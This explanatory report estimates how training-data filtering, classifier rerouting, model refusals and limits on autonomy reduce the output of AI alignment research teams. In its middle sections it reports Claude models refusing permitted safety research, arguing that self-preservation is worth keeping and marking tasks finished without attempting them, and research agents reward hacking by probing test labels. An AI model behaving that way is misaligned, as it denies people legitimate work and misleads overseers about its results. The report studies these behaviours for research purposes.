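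O'Brien and three co-authors trained models with and without text about ways to subvert oversight and the defences against them. The models trained without this text knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

However, an alignment assistant needs to know about more than general machine learning. It may have to design a test for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, or build a honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave. An assistant that has never read about either would probably do this badly and miss flaws in other people's designs. It might also be worse at recognising reward hacking in its own work, and it would give poorer advice to people who ask about the risks of AI.

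These objections apply much more to removing all writing about AI than to Cam's narrower proposal. Training data can include explanations of what a honeypot is but leave out which honeypots the developer uses. If a task requires those details, a researcher can supply them, although the assistant then has the information that the filter was supposed to withhold. The narrow filter would make an assistant only slightly less useful for work such as writing tools to look inside a model. The loss would be greater for designing oversight, where a scheming assistant could also do the most harm.

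A developer could instead filter only the models it tests and keep an unfiltered one as the assistant, but this requires a second model. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, and is studying removable modules as an alternative.

### Assistants limited to one subject

A developer can also train a model almost entirely on one subject, instead of removing a subject from the training data. Biology already has many such models. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), they are smaller than frontier language models and learn mostly from biological data, which makes them easier to train and share. The protein models whose training data Maiwald and colleagues filtered are examples. They can predict the effect of a mutation, but they can't plan an experiment or write the code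 for it.

In a small comparison Rathi and Radford ran when they built the classifier for their filter, a specialised model did better on its own subject than a larger general model. Their specialised model, with 224 million parameters, scored 0.894 at recognising medical words in web text, on a scale where 1 is perfect. ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812.

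Very little of this advantage came from medical training data. When Rathi and Radford replaced half of the general text with medical papers, the score on web text fell from 0.880 to 0.877, and the score on another test set rose by about as little. Changing the model design and making the model larger helped far more. ModernBERT-large is also tiny compared with a frontier model. The result is good evidence that a small model can do a narrow labelling job with little compute, but it only weakly supports the idea that a specialist could match a frontier model at research in its own field.

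The hypothetical team lost 20% of its output with an assistant that matched the full model at engineering but helped with nothing else. An assistant even better at engineering would reduce that loss but not remove it, because the team's other work takes 50 hours without help, while the team finishes the entire project in 47.9 hours with the full model.

| Invented example: engineering speedup from the specialist | Project time in hours | Output loss |
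|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 28% |
| 5 (same as the full model) | 60 | 20% |
| 10 | 55 | 13% |
| Unlimited | 50 | 4% |

The team could recover most of this lost output by using an older general model for reading, writing and ideas. If the older model were as good as the full model at those tasks, and the specialist matched the full model at engineering, the team would lose no output.

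## Measuring what is lost when requests are blocked or rerouted

A developer can also leave a model's knowledge intact and control which requests it answers. The clearest case is Anthropic's June 2026 release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version, which passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same trained model, so only the safeguards can make them differ. A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart are trained separately, so they may also differ by chance.

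### What happens to a flagged request

Before Fable 5 answers, classifiers check the request for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and search results. A researcher can therefore trigger a block by supplying a document that covers one of these subjects, even if the question is harmless.

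If the classifiers flag nothing, the researcher gets the full model. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in such sessions. If the classifiers flag a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it and the researcher sees a notice. The conversation stays with Opus until the researcher switches back, which may set off the classifiers again because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

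The API, the interface through which other software sends requests, does not reroute flagged requests to another model by default. Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, and researchers get no answer unless they have turned on automatic fallback or their software retries with another model.

The same question about a software flaw can help a defender or an attacker, and Anthropic chose broad safeguards over precise ones so that it could launch sooner. It rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to Opus 4.8.

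### A formula for the loss

A team can estimate what it loses from this kind of restriction as follows:

output loss ≈ (share of work caught × gap to the fallback model) + cost of not knowing

The share caught is the portion of the team's own work that is blocked or rerouted, measured by time rather than number of requests. The gap is the output the team would lose if the fallback model handled all of its work. The loss from uncertainty is what the team loses when it can't tell whether it got the full model's best answer.

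The hypothetical team's project takes 47.9 hours with the full model, which makes engineering five times as fast. The table shows how much output the team loses if the classifiers catch only engineering work, excluding any loss from not knowing.

| Invented example: engineering work caught | Fallback makes it 4 times as fast | Fallback makes it 2.3 times as fast | No answer, so people do it unaided |
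|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| 35% | 2% | 8% | 23% |
| 100% | 5% | 19% | 46% |

The quality of the fallback matters as much as how often the team needs it. When the classifiers flag 35% of the engineering work, the team loses 2% of its output with a good fallback and 23% with none. The testing company Vals AI found a similar contrast on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

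### How much work the classifiers catch

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. An alignment team can't assume the same rate for its own sessions, because the figure averages over all users, most of whom probably never ask about hacking or viruses. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside testers, who found much higher fallback rates on some benchmarks.

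| Test | Tasks or questions blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests of useful work) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The subject explains much of the variation. On Agents' Last Exam, for instance, the classifiers flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Longer tasks are probably also more likely to set off a classifier, since the agent reads and writes more. If each step had a one in 1,000 chance of setting one off, a 20-step task would do so 2% of the time and a 500-step task 39% of the time. Anthropic found that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so the full model may be most useful in the sessions most likely to fall back.

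Blocking and rerouting will affect some alignment teams much more than others. A team that tests whether a model can break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) would probably trigger the cybersecurity classifier constantly, while a team that studies how a small model represents facts might never trigger it. Anthropic's distillation classifier also covers attempts to extract the summary of Fable's thinking, which is a less obvious problem for researchers who study how models reason.

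Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, then relaunched it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The share of requests flagged therefore changes when Anthropic adjusts its software, and a team that measured it in June would have had to measure it again after the relaunch.

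The loss from blocked or rerouted requests is fairly easy to measure. The API returns a category with each classifier block, so a team can log the blocks for a few weeks, add up the working hours they affected, and see which classifier is responsible.

### How far behind the fallback model is

On Anthropic's small language-model training task, the speedups were 69.6 for Mythos 5 and 32.6 for Opus 4.8. If the fallback's engineering speedup were lower in the same proportion, it would be 2.3 instead of 5. The third column of the earlier table is based on this estimate.

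That is probably too pessimistic, because these speedups measure how much faster the program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. Anthropic treats a speedup of more than 4 on this task as equivalent to four to eight hours of skilled human work, and both models far exceeded that threshold. Opus 4.8 doubled the program's speed about five times, and Mythos 5 doubled it about six times. A researcher who asked either model for help would spend about the same time describing the task and would end up with a much faster program.

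Broader tests show smaller gaps. With 8% of tasks falling back, Fable 5 scored 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index. If the full model's advantage is about the same on every task, it would have scored about 3.8% higher than Opus 4.8 without the fallbacks, so rerouting lowered its score by roughly 0.3%.

The gap is wider on long agent tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus, although those tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest. A lower pass rate can take much more of a researcher's time than a slower program does. When the fallback model fails at a task that the full model could finish, the researcher may have to do the whole task by hand, as in the last column of the earlier table.

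The gap also depends on which model serves as the fallback. Anthropic later switched to a newer model, Opus 5, for biology and chemistry requests, while Opus 4.8 still handled requests about offensive hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares Opus 5 with the full model on CoBench, a test based on problems Anthropic's engineers had solved. Each model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from before the solution and has to find the cause of the problem. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, which scored somewhat higher than Mythos 5.

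On that evidence, an alignment team whose work resembles CoBench would lose almost nothing when Opus 5 answered instead. But Anthropic suspects the result may be an artifact of the test, because its staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. METR also found Mythos 5.1 much better than Opus 5 in a version of a public contest to speed up training a small language model, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 on similar tasks.

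### The safeguard that users could not see

Not knowing about the restrictions did the most harm in the first days after the launch. Anthropic's announcement listed three subjects that would lead to a fallback. Only the 319-page system card mentioned a fourth, the development of frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training on many chips at once, and AI chip design.

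Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests without telling the user, rather than pass them to another model, according to the wording quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026). It could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the activity inside the model, or using a lightly retrained version. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

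Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that open-model developers, policy experts and AI safety researchers began objecting to the limits within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his research in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its own top model for frontier research.

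*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking many friends who do safety research about the safeguard, and almost none could tell whether it covered their work. Some of them study how to make models safer during pre-training or post-training, which involves much of the same code as building a frontier model. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had also flagged many harmless requests, so researchers expected this safeguard to catch more than its description suggested. They couldn't check by trying it, because a weakened answer would look like an ordinary one. As a result, they were extremely hesitant to use Fable at all.

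That hesitation could easily have delayed research more than the safeguard itself. If Fable 5 had become useless for 0.03% of the invented team's engineering, the project would have taken less than a minute longer. If the team had instead gone back to an older model that makes engineering 4 times as fast, the project would have taken 2.5 hours longer, about 200 times the delay, and the team would have lost 5% of its output.

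The effect on a few teams may also be much larger than the 0.03% average. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affected about 30% of their requests. They probably sent far more than average, which would make the true share lower, but an alignment team inside one of them could not have assumed that the average applied to its own work. The team might also have dropped a good idea because an experiment failed on deliberately weakened code.

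Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for doing so silently. It restricted the work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms, and a technical block would limit them too. Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risk was, and it intended the safeguard to leave most AI research unaffected.

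Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought an invisible one could be narrower, ready sooner, and wrong about very few requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds a plausible technical argument. Many automated attacks send a model thousands of variations of a request and keep the ones that get through, which is much harder when a failed attempt only looks like a slightly worse answer. But the author wonders why Anthropic did not use the same method against hacking, where the danger seems greater.

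Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the classifier might flag more harmless requests by mistake.

The change was clearly an improvement for researchers who had been avoiding Fable. Even if the new classifier rerouted all their requests, they would be using the older model they would have chosen anyway, apart from the interruptions. A team that had trusted the silent version might lose slightly more than before. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was soon rerouted to Opus 4.8 while asking about possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was so good that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

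Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded model switches in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so outside testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. An alignment team that measures how often Fable deceives people, or uses Fable to grade other models, has to do the same. Otherwise it will attribute any answers from another model to Fable.

### The safeguard in later versions of Fable

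The safeguard on frontier development stayed in place after the dispute. In its guide to model switching for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic says the safeguard covers a narrow set of tasks, such as infrastructure for training on many chips, chip design, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Anthropic also says that, as of September 2026, the classifiers for frontier development, biology, and distillation are among those with the lowest false-positive rates. If so, the increase in false positives that the company warned about in June was probably temporary, but it has not published the rates.

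It is less clear whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, kept the frontier-development safeguard. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only cybersecurity and biology safeguards. This is only weak evidence that the frontier-development safeguard is gone, because the Fable 5 announcement also left it out.

The other classifiers also changed. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Biologists gained less from the changes, and Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research. An alignment team that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge would probably still have to apply for special access.

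### When the model itself refuses

A model can also decline a request that no classifier has blocked. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes the two cases by the category that comes with a classifier block, which names the classifier. The model's own refusals can restrict alignment research even when the developer didn't intend them to.

The best evidence comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research. The models worked as research assistants in an AI company simulated by another AI. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did not show similar refusals.

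The purpose of the research had the most effect on refusals. The two Claude models refused far more often when the aim was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or less likely to report its users to the authorities without good reason, than when the aim was to make it better at mathematics. They sometimes argued that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping. They also objected to helping with their own training, and to making broad changes to models already in use without human approval. Telling them that the research concerned a different model did not change their overall refusal rate.

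In some scenarios the model worked alone and had a tool for reporting that the task was finished. Both Claude models often used this tool without attempting the task. Sometimes they did the work after two or three automatic reminders. A researcher who left such an agent running overnight without reminders could find in the morning that it had not attempted the task.

These results don't show how often a normal alignment team would run into refusals, because Souly and colleagues chose safety topics that had already provoked unusual behaviour, and part of their setup steered the simulation towards situations that a model might object to. The models' responses also sometimes mentioned that the situation might be a test. Without a reasoning step, this happened in 26.5% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.7% for the early Opus 4.5.

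Models rarely refused requests in the institute's real work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the test scenarios because the work involved research on deception. It also refused to edit transcripts to make them look like ordinary use to the models being tested. It agreed after a researcher wrote a page explaining why the work was important, but the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

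The same formula applies to these refusals. A team needs to know how much of its work the model refuses and how well the team can do that work another way. A team that could switch to GPT-5 would lose only the difference in performance between the two models on the refused tasks, plus the time spent trying to get the first model to comply. A team confined to a single company's models could lose much more, because the refused tasks are alignment research.

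*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a much smaller test, suggests that wording alone can cause some refusals. It gave four older models 100 harmful requests with their context and asked for harmless versions of a similar length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often over three runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave poor or incomplete answers, which a count of refusals would miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

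The test involved one unusual task and models that are now long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how often current models refuse. The results do suggest that an easy first step after a refusal is to describe the task without its purpose. That works when the task is paraphrasing, but no rewording can hide the purpose of a request to make a model less inclined to preserve itself.

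## Measuring what is lost without autonomous action

A question-answering model may know as much as the full model and never refuse a question, but a person still has to run each experiment, report the result and ask what to try next. An agent runs the experiments and decides what to try next without waiting for a person, so work can continue at night.

### How many experiments a person can keep going

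The loss depends heavily on how long each experiment takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model needs five minutes to read a result and write the next experiment, which an agent starts immediately. With a question-answering model, a person takes half an hour, on average, to notice that an experiment has finished, and then 20 minutes to get the next one running, including the model's five. The person works eight hours a day and leaves one experiment running overnight.

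| Length of one experiment | Experiments per day with an agent | Experiments per day with a question-answering model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96 | 8 |
| 2 hours | 11.5 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 0.9 |

The table describes a single line of work, in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. Each experiment needs 20 minutes of a person's attention, so three two-hour experiments take only an hour of it a day, and one person can run several lines at once. But a person can start at most 24 experiments in an eight-hour day, while nine agents would complete about 104 two-hour experiments a day.

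The drop in experiments is larger than the drop in research output. If the invented team's engineering speedup fell from 5 to 1.3, in proportion to the number of two-hour experiments, the team would lose 37% of its output, compared with 24% in the original example. The true loss should be lower, because people read, write and plan while they wait.

Autonomy is worth little to a team that waits a day or more for each training run. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where methods that try huge numbers of candidate answers have worked well because checking each one takes very little computation. Alignment experiments on small models are usually closer to program search in speed, so teams that run them have more to lose from a ban on agents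 than most laboratory scientists do.

### Gwern's argument for agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs able to act will outcompete "tool AIs", which only give people information. He bases this on both economics and intelligence.

The economic reason is Amdahl's law again. As the AI improves, the person working with it takes up a growing share of the time, and eventually it becomes worthwhile to replace them, even with an AI that is worse in some respects. Gwern adds that people may stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

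Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn and reason. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next gets more out of the same resources. In statistics, for example, researchers who analyse results as they arrive can often stop a trial after a fraction of the usual sample. An agent can also choose not to act, in which case it works as a tool AI. If it has enough experience to know when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool AI on any task.

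The economic argument applies well to research with quick experiments, as the table shows. The chess example is less convincing for alignment. Every chess game has a clear result, so players could see when human advice had stopped helping. Alignment research often has no clear result, and agents still make mistakes that people catch, such as the nearly identical training runs in Epoch AI's test.

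The argument about intelligence implies that an agent should be at least as good as a tool AI, but it doesn't establish how much better. Many of Gwern's examples happen during training or inside the model's computation, so a developer can keep those and still have a person run the experiments. A full model with its tools switched off should therefore lose mainly speed. A model built without agency from the start could lose ability as well.

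### How Scientist AI would answer questions and choose experiments

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building Scientist AI, an AI that does not act autonomously. They worry that an AI will develop dangerous aims, such as preserving itself, if developers reward it for achieving goals or train it to imitate people. Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their own uncertainty.

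*The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes a user entering a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day, and receiving the probability that it is true, such as 0.05. The training data separates established facts from records of what people said, so the system should learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

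The system also estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so it returns "no prediction".

A predictor that outputs only a probability gives researchers much less than an ordinary chatbot, which can also write their code and draft their papers. Other software around the predictor would have to do that work.

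The 2025 paper does describe how the system could help choose experiments. It would prefer those with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the competing theories:

information gain = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it

Suppose a model cheats on coding tests, and a researcher thinks it equally likely that the model is pursuing a high score or that it misunderstood the instructions. The researcher's uncertainty is one bit. The researcher could clarify the instructions and see whether the cheating continues. If the probability that it continues is 90% under the first theory and 10% under the second, the experiment would yield an expected 0.53 bits of information. An experiment whose result had probabilities of 60% and 40% under the two theories would yield only 0.03 bits.

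Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose informative experiments, using outcomes that the Scientist AI simulates. People would still run the experiments, so the delays in the earlier table would remain. If experiments take two hours, each one would have to be almost four times as informative to make up for the slower pace. An agent could choose its own experiments the same way and keep its full speed advantage.

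The 2025 paper argues that a system with interpretable theories could predict at least as well as a single large neural network, and that more computing power would make the system both safer and more accurate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if both papers are right, an accurate predictor that waits for people could still produce less research than an agent.

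Bengio and colleagues largely agree with Gwern about competition between developers. They think competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope coordination will be easier if there is a safer way to get many of the benefits.

### What LawZero has built and measured since

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. An alignment team therefore can't yet measure how long its work takes with a Scientist AI product and compare that with how long it takes with an agent.

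LawZero's main technical result so far is a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) group all the predictors that training might produce by how well they meet the training objective. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, times the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They give reasons to expect both quantities to be small, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

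The 2026 paper contains little about how useful the system would be. It lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but gives no algorithm for meeting them. Its accuracy claims apply as data and computing power approach infinity, and it leaves experimental tests for future work. One experiment on LawZero's research page shows that open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activity. This is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test Scientist AI.

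An outside test gives some idea of how much ordinary models could improve. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checked whether seven models give probabilities that are consistent with each other, which is one aim of Scientist AI's training. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a news source is careful, a 90% probability that a claim is true if the source is careful, and a 50% probability that it is true if the source isn't. The model should then give a 78% probability that the claim is true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the calculated one.

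The two differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were substantially inconsistent, and rewording the question did not fix this. Consistency is only part of what LawZero wants, because a consistent model can still be wrong or dishonest. But the best ordinary models are already close to the target on this measure, at least for short questions. For now, a developer that wants a non-agentic assistant would probably do best to switch off the tools of a model it already has.

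### Nine agents working on an alignment problem

The best-known test of autonomous alignment research is Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to teach it. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AIs smarter than themselves.

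The problem has a single measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the student to 70% recovers half of the gap.

Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Wen and colleagues then started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each had an isolated workspace, the code for the existing methods, and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. The agents shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

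Anthropic says that without the assigned directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

The agents developed their methods on a dataset of chat responses. On new datasets, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

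The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and used that instead of the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the correct labels for individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

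### How much of the result came from autonomy

The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 doesn't measure the value of autonomy, because too much else changed. The researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. The agents also had 800 hours of working time, compared with about 112 for two people working eight-hour days for seven days. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate. Most importantly, nobody tried the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 limited to answering questions.

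The hypothetical delays from earlier give a rough idea of what that would have required. Each training run in the study took less than two hours. If a full cycle took two hours and five minutes, the agents would have run about 384 experiments in 800 hours. A person who needed 20 minutes to start each one would have spent 128 hours, or 16 working days, just starting experiments. With shorter runs, the agents would have run more experiments and saved more human time.

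The team's development runs contain two more direct clues, though Wen and colleagues did not confirm either at full scale. In one, they made the agents follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse the results, and repeat. The agents did better without a set workflow, when they ran small experiments to check an idea's main assumption before committing to full training. The fixed sequence made them start full training too early.

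In the other, Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and progress was much slower. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and agents free to change direction would have dropped them after early bad results. This is similar to asking a question-answering model for a research plan and then carrying it out without consulting the model again. A researcher who returns to the model after each result can avoid persisting with bad ideas, but faces the delays in the table.

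A clean test would randomly assign tasks to the same model with or without its tools. METR's developer trials compared work done with AI to work done without it, so they can't separate the value of agents from the value of advice.

A much larger study also had no chat comparison, but it suggests what agents do well in research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier concludes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that raters who did not know which papers were by agents scored the agents' papers higher than recent human preprints on rigour, but lower on novelty and significance.

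A question-answering model can't run code to check a claim, but a person could supply new ideas without having to run every experiment.

### Letting the model act within limits

A developer can choose something between a question-answering model and an agent that works alone for days. Zitnik describes a division of labour for biomedicine in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Bengio and colleagues mention restricting an AI to a narrow field, a limited set of actions and short-term planning.

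How much human approval slows the agent depends on how often it has to stop. The next table assumes two-hour experiments, the same half-hour delay, and five minutes of human review per experiment.

| Invented example | Experiments per day | Person's time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering model, person runs everything | 3 | 60 minutes |
| Agent needs approval before each experiment | 3 | 15 minutes |
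| Agent stops for review after every three experiments | 6 | 30 minutes |
| Person approves a full day's experiments each morning | 11 | 55 minutes |
| Agent needs no approval | 11.5 | None |

If a person must approve each experiment, a single line of work goes no faster than it would with a question-answering model, because the agent still sits idle until somebody notices that it has finished. But the person can supervise more lines, since they could approve 96 experiments in an eight-hour day, compared with 24 if they had to start each one by hand. For a team with enough chips and separate questions, this could recover much of the lost output. If the invented team's engineering speedup were 4 with an agent that needs approval, it would lose 5% of its output instead of 24%.

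Approving a whole day's work at once saves the most time, but it could bring back the problem with fixed plans. The person might do better to approve a question, a budget, and a list of data and tools the agent may use, then let it choose experiments within those limits. The agent could then drop a bad idea after the first result.

Less frequent review gives weaker protection. A review every six hours could stop an agent from spending days exploiting a flawed score, but it can't stop a harmful action that takes seconds. Requiring approval before each action could stop it, if the reviewer understands what they are approving. Gwern warns that people check a tool AI's answers less as they come to trust it. A reviewer with 96 experiments to approve in a day would also probably check them less carefully than one with three.

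LawZero's guardrail would hand approval to another AI. If each approval took one minute, the agent would still complete about 11 two-hour experiments a day, so it would regain almost all the lost speed. The developer would then rely on the guardrail to recognise dangerous actions, and Bengio and colleagues say their proof does not cover the safety of agents built on top of their predictor.

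## Testing whether a weaker assistant can work on a stronger model

The estimates so far mostly treat a restricted assistant as slower than the full model, or as unable to help with a few tasks. The loss could be much larger if an assistant can't do alignment work on a model more capable than itself. An alignment team's main job is to train, test and monitor its developer's newest model. If this work requires an equally capable assistant, a restricted one will soon be useless for it.

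Suppose half of the invented team's 50 hours of engineering concerns the newest model. If the restricted assistant gives no help with that half and matches the full model at everything else, the project takes 67.9 hours instead of 47.9, and the team loses 29% of its output. If it also matches the full model on that half, the team loses nothing.

### Fixing ten alignment failures in small models

The closest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. They assigned agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, power seeking and revealing private information.

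For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a description of it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code before each run and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

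The ban on copying makes the study more relevant to weaker assistants, which have no better answers for a stronger model to copy. In 74% of the methods, the agents built training data from the small model's own outputs. For sycophancy, nearly all of them trained the model on answers where it had not given in to the user. An assistant can work this way without answering questions better than the model it trains, as long as it knows how to set up the training.

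Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the safety gap that a method closed. This measure is similar to the "gap recovered" in the April 2026 study, but it defines the gap as the distance from the small model's score before training to a perfect score. They combined the benchmark scores for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark.

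The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The fixes still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly worked when tested with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns.

The fixes probably did some damage. The small models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's tests for lost abilities were too short to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

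The results suggest that a fix found on a small model can carry over to a somewhat larger one. But this part of the study didn't test a weak assistant on a strong model, because even its larger models were far weaker than Opus 4.8.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. These researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150.

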